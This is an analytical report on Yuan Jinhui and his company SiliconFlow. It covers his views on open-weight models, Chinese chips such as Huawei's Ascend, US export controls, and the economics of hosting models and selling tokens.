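# Yuan Jinhui's views on open-weight models and China's AI race with the US

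## Who Yuan Jinhui is and how he moved from training software to running models

Yuan Jinhui (袁进辉) is a Chinese computer scientist and entrepreneur. He founded and heads SiliconFlow (硅基流动), a Beijing company that runs AI models built by other developers and sells their output over the internet. Before that he founded OneFlow, which made software for training neural networks. He has commented publicly on China's open models, the shortage of computing power, and how hard it is to earn money from the models or from computing power.

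Yuan's views are of interest because he deals closely with both model developers and chipmakers and has money at stake in what they do. SiliconFlow needs developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba to keep publishing their models, and it needs chips to run them on. Some of these companies also own shares in SiliconFlow. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, holds 7.42%, more than any other institution, according to the financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网, *硅基流动赴港上市获进展 IPO备案申请获接收*, 2026). SiliconFlow's *History, Development and Corporate Structure* also lists as investors the chip designer Biren, the AI company SenseTime and Hubble Technology, an investment arm of Huawei. Zhipu, another model developer, bought shares in an early round and later transferred them to an affiliated fund.

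### What the company sells

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means finding good values for those numbers, and it takes a great deal of computing power before anyone uses the model. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the file and run it, whether or not the developer also publishes the training code and data. Yuan, like much of the industry, calls such models "open-source".

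Inference is running a trained model to produce answers. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. It writes one token at a time, and each takes a new pass through its parameters. Under model as a service (MaaS), a customer sends text to a provider's servers, gets the model's answer back and pays by the token, without owning any chips. SiliconFlow's customers mostly buy credit in advance, and the company counts both the tokens they send and the ones they receive.

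Anyone can download the same open-weight model, so providers have to compete on how well they run it. Much of that depends on the inference engine, the software that schedules a model's work on the chips. A chip generating text for one user spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. If the engine groups requests from many users, each fetch serves all of them, and the chip produces far more tokens per hour. SiliconFlow wrote its own engine, which Yuan has declined to make open-source.

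SiliconFlow had supported more than 170 models by June 2026 and handled about 578.5 billion tokens a day that April, according to the full Chinese text of its listing application, the *申請版本* ("application version"). Frost & Sullivan, a consultancy that SiliconFlow hired for the application, ranked it fourth among Chinese token suppliers in 2025, with 1.5% of the volume. Yuan has first-hand experience of the market, but he does not speak for the companies that handle most of its traffic.

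### OneFlow and the bet on training software

Yuan earned his doctorate under Zhang Bo, a pioneer of AI research in China, and started OneFlow in 2017, according to The Bamboo Works' *SiliconFlow does AI integration*. In between, he worked at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing.

OneFlow's product was a deep learning framework, the layer of software between a model and the chips that train it. A researcher describes the model as a series of mathematical operations. The framework works out how each parameter should change after each batch of examples and sends the arithmetic to the hardware. The two leading frameworks were American, Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch. Nearly all small and mid-sized Chinese AI companies relied on American open-source software of this kind, since writing a framework from scratch takes a lot of time. The South China Morning Post's *China’s reliance on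 US-origin platforms for deep learning raises questions* described a Shanghai start-up, the maker of a system that detects abnormalities in X-rays, whose engineers had picked both TensorFlow and PyTorch over Chinese alternatives.

Yuan had two reasons for trying anyway. Researchers released new models every day, but the underlying framework changed little, so he thought it was a better foundation for a lasting company. He also expected models to become very large and saw an opening in that.

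A model with 175 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, fills about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and training it takes several times that much additional memory for intermediate values. The best Nvidia chips that year held 40 or 80 gigabytes, so engineers had to split such a model across chips and keep the chips synchronized. The established frameworks were built around an easier case, in which every chip holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. Splitting the model itself required laborious hand-written code. Yuan's engineers built OneFlow to automate this. A programmer would write code as if for one enormous chip, and the framework would divide the work among the real ones.

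OneFlow open-sourced the framework in the summer of 2020. The following year Yuan, then 40, gave an interview for the South China Morning Post article *How one man’s dream to rival Google’s AI chief reflects China’s quest*. By then his staff had grown from three people to more than 50. He believed it was only a matter of time before OneFlow rivaled TensorFlow and PyTorch as the mainstream choice. Success would make him China's counterpart to Jeff Dean, the computer scientist who then led Google's AI research.

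The interview is an early sign that Yuan measured himself against two American products and one American engineer. It is weaker evidence of what he thought about the United States. The newspaper wrote the headline's phrase "quest for tech supremacy" and described Yuan as one of the scientists who might help China become an "AI superpower." The ambition Yuan himself stated was about a piece of software and who would use it.

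By his own account the bet failed commercially. OneFlow went four years without revenue. The Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, became the basis of nearly all large language models. A Transformer is a stack of near-identical layers, so once engineers had worked out how to divide one such model among many chips, they could use much the same recipe for the next. They could patch an existing framework instead of adopting a new one, as Nvidia did for PyTorch with Megatron-LM and Microsoft did with DeepSpeed. The patched tools were good enough, and users had no strong reason to leave software they already knew.

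Yuan predicted early and correctly that models would become enormous. He also expected them to keep changing, which would have kept a flexible framework valuable, but they largely stopped changing at the level that mattered to his product. When he forecasts technology and business together, this episode is a reason to assess the two separately, since here he was right only about the technology.

### 2023 and the turn to inference

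The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made OneFlow's engineers more valuable, because few people in China had experience training systems at that scale. Early in 2023 Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, set up Light Year Beyond (光年之外) to build a Chinese competitor to OpenAI, and he bought OneFlow that spring. The plan lasted a few months, until Wang stepped back for health reasons in June and Meituan took over Light Year Beyond.

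Yuan then started another company, SiliconFlow. He registered it on 29 August 2023 and put up all of its initial capital, one million yuan. SiliconFlow names Liu Juncheng (now its chief technology officer), Zeng Hua, Zhao Zhen and Hu Jian as his co-founders. Yuan had left the previous venture on good enough terms that Wang invested in the new one. In the first funding round, in December 2023, Wang paid five million yuan for one block of shares at the going price. He also bought a second, larger block at face value, for 30,499 yuan. Tianjin Sankuai, a Meituan company, joined the next round.

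This time Yuan chose to work on running models, known as inference, instead of training them. Commercially, this addressed the troubles OneFlow had faced. Demand for training software depends on the number of developers, and the few companies that train large models employ engineers who can adapt free tools to their needs. Every company that uses a model needs inference, and demand for it grows with the number of users and how much each of them asks.

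Later figures support this. The research firm IDC put Chinese enterprises' use of MaaS at 114 trillion tokens in 2024 and 1.94 quadrillion in 2025, a seventeenfold rise in a year, as The Bamboo Works reported. Nobody had those figures when Yuan made the decision in August 2023, and Chinese developers had not yet published the open models that later brought SiliconFlow most of its attention. In a statement quoted in Yicai Global's *AliCloud Leads Fundraiser for Chinese AI Infrastructure Builder SiliconFlow*, Yuan tied the company's explosive growth in 2025 to the rise of open models, naming Qwen and DeepSeek, and to soaring demand for inference. His statement explains why the choice attracted users, but it is weaker evidence of what he foresaw when he made it.

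SiliconFlow's software, like OneFlow's, sits between models and chips. At OneFlow, Yuan had to win users away from free American frameworks that were good enough. He now sells the service of running free models, so other developers' open releases, which used to compete with his product, are closer to raw material for his business.

SiliconFlow took longer to move from selling software to selling tokens than its founding date suggests. It earned its first revenue, 6,000 yuan, in December 2023. It opened its pay-by-token service in May 2024, but 85% of that year's revenue still came from installing its software in customers' own data centres. In 2025, the public cloud business brought in slightly more than half of revenue. Offering DeepSeek's models on Huawei's Ascend chips made the company widely known that year. By February 2025, Yuan was recommending the same line of work to other Chinese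 firms, according to the headline of a Caixin Global article about him, *Boost Inference to Follow in DeepSeek's Footsteps, AI Veteran Tells Chinese Firms* (2025).

### The record of his views

Evidence of Yuan's views comes from his interviews, mostly with Chinese media, and from his own writing. He posts on social media under the pen name 老师木 and on a WeChat account called "Non-mainstream Entrepreneurship Notes". Another source is SiliconFlow's several-hundred-page application to list its shares in Hong Kong, available since 30 June 2026.

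The interviews and posts are Yuan's own words, though he often spoke while raising money or defending his company's prices. SiliconFlow lists Yuan, now 45, as its chairman, chief executive, general manager and financial controller, so he is more responsible for the application's contents than most founders would be. But bankers and lawyers help write such documents, and "we" in them means the company. The application's statements about open ecosystems are therefore SiliconFlow's position, and can be attributed to Yuan only where he has said something similar himself. The application is especially useful for figures that a founder can leave out of an interview, including the company's losses.

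SiliconFlow applied to list under Chapter 18C of the Hong Kong exchange's rules, which admits "specialist technology" companies that fail the usual financial tests. It counts as a "pre-commercial company" because its revenue is below the chapter's threshold, and the application carries a warning that such companies have a higher risk of collapse. The published application is a draft that the exchange may still accept, return or reject.

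A mainland company also has to file its plans with the China Securities Regulatory Commission before it can list abroad. The commission received SiliconFlow's filing on 19 October 2026 and listed its status as "received" on 30 October, according to 东方财富网's *硅基流动赴港IPO备案申请状态显示为“已接收” 拟冲刺“AI Token工厂第一股”* (2026). That status means officials have begun to process the filing, not that they have approved it. On 20 November the commission published requests for further material from 15 companies, including SiliconFlow, according to the financial site 中金在线's *新股消息* (2026). It asked SiliconFlow to explain how it set the price for investors who became shareholders in the 12 months before the filing.

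Investors paid about 151 yuan a share in the February and March 2026 round, 218 yuan in April and 304 yuan in June, three weeks before the company applied to list. Yuan sold some of his own shares alongside the April and June rounds, each time at the previous round's price, for a total of 25 million yuan. He had also sold shares for 13.5 million yuan in January 2025, days before DeepSeek's R1 model made his company famous.

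## What he says about open models and the race with the US

In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Yuan predicted that applications built on open models such as DeepSeek's would multiply. He had been more reserved in August 2024, when he considered logical reasoning the remaining weakness. R1 was an open model built to reason through a problem in writing before answering, so it probably contributed to his optimism. He also had a commercial reason to be optimistic, since R1 was bringing SiliconFlow a surge of new users.

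### From open weights to applications

The prediction depends on a chain of events. A lab publishes a model's weights, and independent hosts such as Yuan's company, SiliconFlow, compete to run it, which lowers the price per token. Developers can then afford to build products that would have lost money at the old price. Yuan has spoken mostly about the open releases and the demand that follows them, and less about the hosting in between.

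In a July 2024 interview with the journalist Lily Yu, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he wanted the company to concentrate on foundation models and let others build consumer and business products on them. Providing cloud services was not his main goal either. This makes DeepSeek close to an ideal supplier for SiliconFlow, because it pays for the research, gives away the result and has little interest in selling the hosting.

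Customers pay for a model they could download because running it themselves takes chips, security, monitoring and maintenance. Most would rather buy a managed service, as Shao and Graylin (2026) argue in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China to open vs closed?*, an opinion piece for Fortune.

SiliconFlow's *8 Key Insights on AI Infra* (2025) summarizes a November 2025 speech by Pan Yang, whom the company introduced as a co-founder, though he is not among the four it names in its listing application. According to the summary, Pan said that the same open model performs quite differently from one provider to another because many hosts "quantize" it, which means storing its parameters at lower numerical precision. Quantizing saves memory and time but can make the answers worse, so a low price per token may buy a degraded copy of the model.

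Pan also doubted that cheaper tokens make applications cheaper, a point that matters more for Yuan's prediction. The price of any one model may fall tenfold in a year, he said, but users keep moving to the newest and strongest models, whose prices stay fairly stable. Meanwhile, each task uses more and more tokens. If a token costs a tenth as much but a task needs ten times as many, the developer's bill is unchanged. Pan concluded that the cost of running applications had not fallen much. Applications could still multiply, but mainly because the models can do more, and less because of price.

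Traffic on SiliconFlow's platform has grown, as Yuan's prediction would suggest. According to the company's listing application, the daily average rose from 47.8 billion tokens in December 2024 to 163.1 billion in December 2025. By April 2026 it was about 3.5 times higher again, while registered users had risen by only 12%. Most of the recent growth therefore seems to come from heavier use per user. Users could be running more applications, or the same applications could be using more tokens per task, as Pan described.

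*The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), by Hugging Face, provides broader evidence. Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share open models. By mid-2025 it counted more than 113,000 models that developers had adapted from Alibaba's Qwen, compared with 27,000 from Meta's Llama and 6,000 from DeepSeek. It also describes how companies that had previously only made applications, such as Meituan and the social media platform Xiaohongshu, began training and releasing their own models once open releases made strong reasoning cheap. Yuan's prediction leaves out this development.

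### Why he keeps his own engine closed

Yuan is enthusiastic about open models, but he declined to open-source SiliconFlow's inference engine when Liang made that a condition of investing in the company. Drawing on his experience with OneFlow, Yuan said that open-sourcing does not guarantee success and that the business logic has to come first.

Liang had given his own reasons for openness in the interview with Yu, who asked how DeepSeek could protect itself if it published its innovations. He replied that closed source gives only temporary protection against a disruptive technology, and that even OpenAI's closed approach could not stop others from catching up. He thought the lasting advantage was a team that has learned how to innovate. Such a team, he said, loses nothing by publishing and earns respect, which helps it attract talented people. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior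 than a commercial one."

Both men were generalizing from their own companies. High-Flyer, a hedge fund Liang also founded, was paying for DeepSeek's research, and he told Yu that money had never been the problem. OneFlow had published its framework and then earned nothing from it for years.

SiliconFlow also has much more to lose from publishing its engine than DeepSeek had from publishing a model. Anyone can already download the models SiliconFlow runs, and it rents its chips from others. It calls the engine and the system that assigns work to chips its core technology. Customers who install this software in their own data centres pay for licences, setup and maintenance. They brought in 26.1 million yuan in 2025, 47% of the company's revenue. If the engine were free, these customers would have less reason to pay, and rival hosts could use it.

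Building on other people's open weights while keeping one's own engine closed is a consistent commercial strategy, because a company gains when the things its product depends on are cheap and plentiful and the product itself is hard to get elsewhere. It would be inconsistent only if Yuan believed that AI companies in general should publish their work, and his answer to Liang suggests that he doesn't. A closed engine also restricts customers less than a closed model does, because a customer who is unhappy with SiliconFlow can take the same open model to another host.

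One weakness of the strategy is that a closed inference engine is worth paying for only while it stays clearly better than free ones such as vLLM. Yuan should recognize this problem from OneFlow, which lost to free software that was good enough.

SiliconFlow nevertheless describes its platform as "open." In the listing application, the word means that the platform works with chips and models from many suppliers, unlike the closed ecosystems of cloud companies that steer customers towards their own. Being open in this sense does not require the code to be public.

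### The dependence on other companies' releases

Most of the tokens SiliconFlow sells come from open models. In its listing application, the company warns investors that it may not always have good ones available. Developers might restrict access to their weights and start charging, especially if their models pull ahead technically. Even models that stay open might fall behind closed ones, and customers would lose interest in tokens from them.

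The first of these dangers follows from Yuan's own reasoning. He keeps his engine closed because the business logic comes first, and a lab that reasoned the same way might close its best model as soon as it had a clear lead. Yu told Liang that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had both started open and later closed their models, and asked whether DeepSeek would do the same. Liang said it would not, because a strong technical ecosystem mattered more.

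He has kept to that so far, and DeepSeek's V4 models, which Shao and Graylin discuss in August 2026, are open. In 2024 Liang had no short-term plans to raise money, but DeepSeek has since reportedly taken more than 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, according to The Bamboo Works, which points out that the company could spend it on building the kind of service that SiliconFlow sells. That could make DeepSeek a stronger competitor to SiliconFlow even if it keeps every model open.

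Baidu moved in the other direction. For years it put closed models first, and Hugging Face describes Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, as openly critical of open source. In 2025 the company released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 series. Hugging Face connects this change to Baidu's renewed investment in its own chips and deep learning framework. Open models attract developers to both and give Baidu some influence over standards. Alibaba similarly develops Qwen alongside its chips and cloud business. ByteDance is more selective, publishing some models and datasets while competing mainly through its products, above all the chatbot Doubao.

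So a company can also have business reasons to publish its models, if it makes its money from something else. This is more reassuring for SiliconFlow than one founder's promise, since several large companies now have commercial reasons to keep releasing weights. But Alibaba and Baidu can give models away partly because they sell cloud services, and both are larger than SiliconFlow in that market.

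Having several suppliers also helps SiliconFlow. Moonshot, Zhipu (which now calls itself Z.ai) and MiniMax all released strong open models in the year after R1, and SiliconFlow could manage if it lost any one of them. It would be in serious trouble only if most of the best labs closed their models at about the same time.

### How far the open models are behind

The other danger is that open models stay open but fall behind closed ones. In his November 2025 speech, Pan estimated that they were three to five months behind. He thought that open language models were close to the best available, but that open models for images, audio and video had further to go. Pan was speaking for a company that sells access to open models, and there is no sign that Yuan has endorsed his numbers.

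Shao and Graylin similarly wrote in August 2026 that open models may be no more than a few months behind. They advocate open models and give no exact figure, so their view only loosely supports Pan's estimate.

Outsiders can compare open models only with publicly available closed ones, not with any stronger models that the laboratories have not released. Months are also an awkward measure of the gap, because when models improve quickly, three months can separate two quite different levels of ability.

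How much the gap matters to SiliconFlow depends on what its customers want. If they always want the strongest model, as Pan said, even a short delay sends some of them elsewhere. Other customers care more about the cost of a finished task. Shao and Graylin note that DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on a widely used index and cost 60% less per task.

### The race with the United States

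Yuan appears to have said very little about the race itself. In February 2025, Caixin Global reported advice, apparently his, that Chinese companies should follow DeepSeek by strengthening their products' "inference capabilities" to offer more powerful applications. This is his closest comment on the race, but it concerns how Chinese companies should respond to a Chinese rival. Caixin Global's summary of the article also mentions US chip restrictions as a reason Chinese developers work so hard on efficiency, but does not attribute that point to Yuan.

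Even the advice is somewhat ambiguous, because the Chinese word 推理 can mean either inference (running a model) or reasoning. Caixin Global explains it as inference. But the advice to a company that wants more powerful applications could just as well be to improve its models' reasoning, which R1 was known for and Yuan had found lacking the previous August.

Liang has been much more direct. He told Yu in 2024 that people often put Chinese AI one or two years behind the United States, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation. China had spent decades applying technology that others invented, and he thought it should now contribute. He also estimated roughly that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the world's best to get the same result. They needed about twice as much because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again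 because they learned less from the same data. He saw publishing openly as part of the solution, because Chinese companies lacked the kind of technical community that had supported Nvidia. No comparable statement from Yuan has come to light, and his company's use of DeepSeek's models does not show that he agrees with Liang.

Shao and Graylin argue that the main contest is between open and closed models rather than between countries. In their view, Chinese companies turned to open releases because they were short of hardware, rather than as part of a grand strategy. Publishing the weights let outside researchers improve the models and let foreign cloud companies pay for much of the computing. That explanation fits a company with few chips better than it fits Alibaba or Baidu, which have their own cloud businesses to promote.

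Whatever the motive, Chinese open models have spread far beyond China, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. Some American commentators see this as a threat, and Shao and Graylin report that they have likened the cheap releases to "dumping" meant to drive American laboratories out of business. Shao and Graylin oppose a ban on open-weight models because American companies would then pay more for AI than companies elsewhere. They respond to the worry that data might end up in China by saying that it stays in the United States if an American company runs the model itself or uses an American host.

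This spread is a success for Chinese laboratories, but so far it has done little for Yuan's company, SiliconFlow. American developers can run Qwen or Kimi through American hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI. SiliconFlow can benefit from China's open models at home, but it earned just 2.1 million yuan abroad in 2025, about 4% of its revenue.

Critics of open weights also worry that criminals or terrorists could misuse a model that anyone can download. SiliconFlow tells investors that customers might use its platform for harmful purposes and that its safeguards might not always work. That warning is about the company's hosted service and doesn't show what Yuan thinks about the safety of publishing weights.

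SiliconFlow's listing application treats the US-China rivalry mostly as a business risk, including a risk to its fundraising. Since January 2025, US rules have restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, semiconductors or quantum technology. SiliconFlow expects that the rules cover it, and that Americans who buy a stake before it lists would probably have to notify the US Treasury. Publicly traded shares are exempt, so a listing would make it easier for Americans to invest. But the exemption may not last, because in February 2025 the US government said it was considering restricting publicly traded securities as well.

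## Scarce computing power and Chinese chips

In December 2024, Liang advised Yuan to prepare at least 20 machines with Nvidia H800 chips, and ideally 80, to run DeepSeek-V3. Yuan estimated that 80 machines would cost five to six million yuan a month and declined. He publicly regretted the decision on 28 January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1, which shares V3's design, was making news around the world.

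The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips. Nvidia made it for China to comply with US export rules, but stricter rules have barred its export there since late 2023. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*, Chinese model providers could by then get only the H20, another variant. A company that wanted H800s in December 2024 therefore had to find ones already in the country.

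Accounts of the episode differ on whether Liang meant 80 chips or 80 servers, which hold eight chips each. Yuan's figures fit servers. At the price he gave, 70,000 to 80,000 yuan a month per server, 80 servers would cost 5.6 to 6.4 million yuan a month, while 80 chips would fill ten servers and cost less than a million. Eighty servers would hold 640 chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a little over three times as many.

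Yuan's caution is easy to understand. SiliconFlow's revenue in 2024 was 7.3 million yuan, and it ended the year with 49.7 million yuan in cash, according to its listing application. The 80 servers alone would have used up that cash in eight or nine months. Turning down the smaller option is harder to defend, since 20 servers would have cost about 1.5 million yuan a month.

### Why DeepSeek's models need so many machines

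V3 and R1 are mixture-of-experts models. Many of their layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router selects eight of them for each token. Each model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, which greatly reduces the computation needed.

Using only some of the experts for each token doesn't save memory the way it saves computation. The next token may use any of the experts, so all of them have to be in memory. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up about 671 gigabytes, so it doesn't fit on a single H800 server, whose eight chips have 640 gigabytes in total.

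Two servers can hold the model but run it inefficiently. Suppose they are generating answers for 256 users at once. Each step produces 256 tokens, and each token goes to eight of the 256 experts, so an expert receives eight tokens on average. That is too few to make good use of each fetch from memory. Adding users would help, but the chips also have to store intermediate results for every conversation in progress, and the experts already take up much of their memory.

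Expert parallelism solves this by spreading the experts over many more chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek does it. A group of 18 H800 servers, with 144 chips, generates the answers. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a chip holds two ordinary experts and one "shared" expert that every token uses. With only 16 chips, each would have to hold 16 ordinary experts. Spreading them out leaves room on the chips for many more conversations, and each expert receives tokens from users across the whole group. The group also keeps 32 spare copies of experts, because some experts receive more tokens than others and their chips would delay the rest.

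Separate groups of four servers read the users' prompts. One group of each kind makes 22 servers, close to the minimum of 20 that Liang recommended, so he was probably describing roughly the smallest installation that would run the model well.

The drawback of this arrangement is the communication it requires between chips. At every mixture-of-experts layer, a token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its eight experts, and the results have to come back before the next layer can start. In the Huawei system that Zuo and colleagues built, this comes to about 170 kilobytes per token per layer. The H800's reduced bandwidth makes these transfers slower. DeepSeek hides much of the delay by splitting the work into two batches, so that the chips calculate one while the data for the other is in transit.

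OneFlow's software had addressed the problem of dividing one model among many chips, so Yuan's engineers had relevant experience. Yuan says SiliconFlow had expert parallelism working by April 2025 and that it multiplied the company's token output dozens of times. A gain that large probably reflects low initial output as well as a good method. When Zuo and colleagues raised the number of conversations per chip from 8 to 96, on a system that already used expert parallelism, output per chip rose less than fourfold. DeepSeek's H800s generate an average of 1,850 tokens a second each. If SiliconFlow had reached that level through a thirtyfold gain, it would have started at about 60 tokens a second per chip.

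### The launch on Huawei's Ascend chips

SiliconFlow had no reserve of H800s, so it turned to Huawei. On 1 February 2025, four days after Yuan publicly expressed regret, it began offering V3 and R1 on Ascend chips. In its listing application, the company says it was the first in the industry to run the two models as a service on Chinese chips.

SiliconFlow's registered users rose from about 127,000 at the end of 2024 to 9.2 million a year later. At first the company couldn't keep up with the traffic and had to limit what free users could do. It also didn't yet have expert parallelism working, so each chip was probably producing far fewer tokens than it could have.

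The shortage explains the timing of the launch, but SiliconFlow also had a financial tie to Huawei. Huawei's fund Hubble first bought shares in a round with agreements dated May 2024 and January 2025, and now holds 4.07%. Two other Chinese chipmakers, Biren and Intellifusion (雲天勵飛), own smaller stakes. Some makers of the Chinese chips that Yuan and his company praise are therefore also SiliconFlow shareholders.

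### What SiliconFlow and Huawei measured

The strongest public evidence for the Ascend service is the June 2025 paper by Zuo and colleagues. Yuan is not an author, but ten of the authors work at SiliconFlow, including his co-founder Liu Juncheng. The rest are from Huawei, which sells the machine they tested.

That machine, the CloudMatrix384, joins 384 Ascend 910 chips in a system that fills 16 racks. In an ordinary data centre, chips exchange data much more slowly between servers than within one. Huawei connected every chip to every other through a fast network whose bandwidth is less than 3% lower between servers than within them. Huawei began the design before mixture-of-experts models became common, but it suits them well because it speeds up the traffic that expert parallelism creates.

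The engineers ran R1 on 256 of the chips, using 160 to write answers and 96 to read prompts. Each Ascend 910 contains two processors, so the 160 chips provided 320 processors, enough for each to hold a single expert per layer. The engineers also rewrote the software for moving tokens between processors so that one processor could write directly into another's memory.

The table shows how fast the chips generated answers, alongside published figures for Nvidia's chips. SGLang is a free inference engine, and TFLOPS is a chip's rated speed in trillions of arithmetic operations per second.

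| System | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek on H800, average in service | 1,850 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek on H800, test run | 2,325 | 1.17 |
| SGLang on H100 | 2,172 | 1.10 |
| CloudMatrix384 | 1,943 | 1.29 |

Zuo and colleagues emphasize the last column, where Huawei's system comes first. But that measure favours chips with less computing power. The rated speeds, inferred from the figures, are about 1,500 TFLOPS for the Ascend and nearly 2,000 for the Nvidia chips. Generating tokens often depends more on how quickly a chip reads its memory than on how quickly it calculates, so a chip that calculates more slowly loses little output and looks efficient. Per chip, the Ascend generated 16% fewer tokens than the H800 in DeepSeek's test run, though the H800 was also handling more conversations at once. The comparison leaves out price and electricity,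 which matter more to a company that sells tokens.

The results for reading prompts are similar. Each Ascend chip processed 5,655 prompt tokens a second, compared with 6,288 for SGLang on the H100. The higher figure in the paper's abstract, 6,688, is a projection that assumes a perfectly even load across the model's experts.

Generating text faster for each user reduces a chip's total output. When each chip produced 1,943 tokens a second, each user received a new token about every 49 milliseconds, or roughly 20 a second. To shorten that interval to 15 milliseconds, the engineers had to cut conversations per chip from 96 to 8, which lowered each chip's output to 538 tokens a second. When traffic surges, a host with too few chips has to either answer slowly or turn users away.

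The engineers also had to convert R1's parameters to 8-bit integers, because the Ascend 910 doesn't support the 8-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek uses. This conversion is a form of quantization, which Pan Yang warned could make a hosted model worse. Zuo and colleagues report that the converted model's accuracy was comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service across 16 benchmarks.

The paper is good evidence that by mid-2025 Chinese chips could run a leading open model at close to the speed of the Nvidia chips they were compared with, but not that they could train one. In inference, the parameters stay fixed and users' requests are largely independent, so if a chip breaks, some answers are lost and the software can send later requests to other chips. Training runs for weeks, and the chips have to combine their results before every new step. A fault can stop the whole run, and small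 numerical errors can build up and ruin it. Zuo and colleagues expect the fast network to help with training too, but they tested only inference.

By June 2026 outsiders were measuring Huawei's chips too. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (2026), by Shan, Quilici and Chen, tracks how well DeepSeek's V4 runs on Huawei, Nvidia and AMD hardware in the weeks after its release. The largest V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as R1, so hosting it takes even more memory. Shan, Quilici and Chen also report a hundredfold performance improvement in 26 days, which suggests that hosts still depend heavily on the kind of software SiliconFlow writes.

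### How Yuan's problem differed from Liang's

In 2024, Liang told Yu that money was not DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Yuan, by contrast, said he turned down the H800s in December that year because of their price. The export ban may have raised that price by limiting supply, but he didn't describe it as the obstacle.

Liang was training models, which takes many powerful, closely connected chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent fund had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including the weaker versions made for China, and had spent more than $500 million on chips. Yuan only had to run finished models. He could put one model on Ascend and another on Nvidia, and a customer paying by the token would have little reason to care which chip was used. Software that works on many kinds of chip would therefore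 help more with Yuan's shortage than with Liang's.

Money also seems to matter more to DeepSeek than it did in 2024. Liang personally put 20 billion yuan into the company's first outside funding round, according to Guiji Guancha Pro (2026).

Liang told Yu that the lack of a technical community also held back Chinese chipmakers, who had only second-hand information about where the technology was going. SiliconFlow's work with Huawei, in which engineers who run models every day helped a chipmaker tune its system, is a small example of the support Liang found missing. Yuan appears to have said little in public about Chinese chips since then, and the clearest later statements come from his company.

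### Rented chips and export controls

SiliconFlow says its platform can use chips from suppliers including Nvidia and AMD. It also has large customer installations running on Ascend chips and on chips from two other Chinese makers, MetaX and Moore Threads. Frost & Sullivan ranks it first in the world by the number of chips and models it supports. That ranking measures breadth, and a host can support many chips without running any of them especially well.

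SiliconFlow rents its computing power from chipmakers, cloud companies and other providers, mostly without long-term contracts that guarantee supply. In 2025 five suppliers accounted for 71% of its purchases. Those purchases averaged nearly 14 million yuan a month, more than twice the bill Yuan had turned down in December 2024. In June 2026 the company signed a 60-month agreement to rent computing power, a far longer commitment than the kind Yuan had once avoided. Its listing application gives stability of supply as one reason for the agreement.

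SiliconFlow tells investors that access to foreign chips is not a critical bottleneck because it uses both foreign and Chinese ones. But it concedes that some American chips are more powerful and work with more software. It also lists restrictions on chips among its main risks, because its suppliers might be unable to get enough good chips at a reasonable price. The rules can also change quickly. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell even the H20 to China.

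Renting chips abroad might not get around the rules either. The company warns that the United States could extend its controls to remote access, so that a Chinese company would need permission to use restricted American chips over the internet.

Chinese chips carry their own legal risk. SiliconFlow warns that the US government might accuse their makers of using American software or equipment in violation of US export rules. A company that only used or maintained the chips could then face an investigation, penalties or a place on the US Entity List, which would restrict its access to American technology. Supporting many kinds of chip therefore protects SiliconFlow better against a shortage of American hardware than against US legal action. SiliconFlow's lawyers consider the company compliant with current US rules in all material respects.

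## Who makes money when models are open and cheap

In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, an open model, and charged one yuan, or about 14 US cents, per million tokens. Alibaba's cloud division then cut the prices of some of its models by up to 97%, and Baidu and Tencent also cut prices, according to DW (2025). DeepSeek reportedly still made a profit at that price. The part of V2 that keeps track of earlier text needed only 5% to 13% as much memory as the usual design, so each chip could serve many more conversations.

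The price war was an early sign of commoditization, in which competing products become interchangeable, buyers choose on price, and margins shrink. Open weights contribute to this because companies hosting the same open model sell nearly the same product, and labs with closed models have to compete with free ones that may be almost as good. In March 2025 Jay Parikh, a Microsoft executive, told staff that models from OpenAI and others were quickly becoming commodities, The Information reported.

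Yuan does not appear to have said this, but it would fit his view that a host should stay neutral between models, since neutrality is most useful when customers switch often.

Commoditization lets a host like SiliconFlow get its models for free, but it also makes the host's own product as easy to replace as the models.

### Yuan's case for hosting

Yuan argued in 2025 that AI cloud services are the best business to be in. He thought profit depends on running the models efficiently and keeping the machines busy. He also thought that neutrality between models was an advantage and that commercialization had become the industry's main question. He said that no technical lead in infrastructure lasts.

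In Yuan's example, renting 40 machines costs three to four million yuan a month, and they can bring in more than ten million if they are fully used. The rent is the same however many customers there are, so if revenue at full use is ten million yuan, paying customers must use 30% to 40% of capacity to cover the rent.

A price cut lowers the revenue from full machines but leaves the rent unchanged:

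| Price cut | Monthly revenue if full (yuan) | Break-even utilization |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 30–40% |
| 25% | 7.5 million | 40–53% |
| 50% | 5 million | 60–80% |
| 75% | 2.5 million | 120–160% (impossible) |

A better inference engine can make up for a lower price. If the price halves but each machine produces twice as many tokens, break-even utilization stays the same. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* explains that the number of tokens a chip produces largely determines the cost per token.

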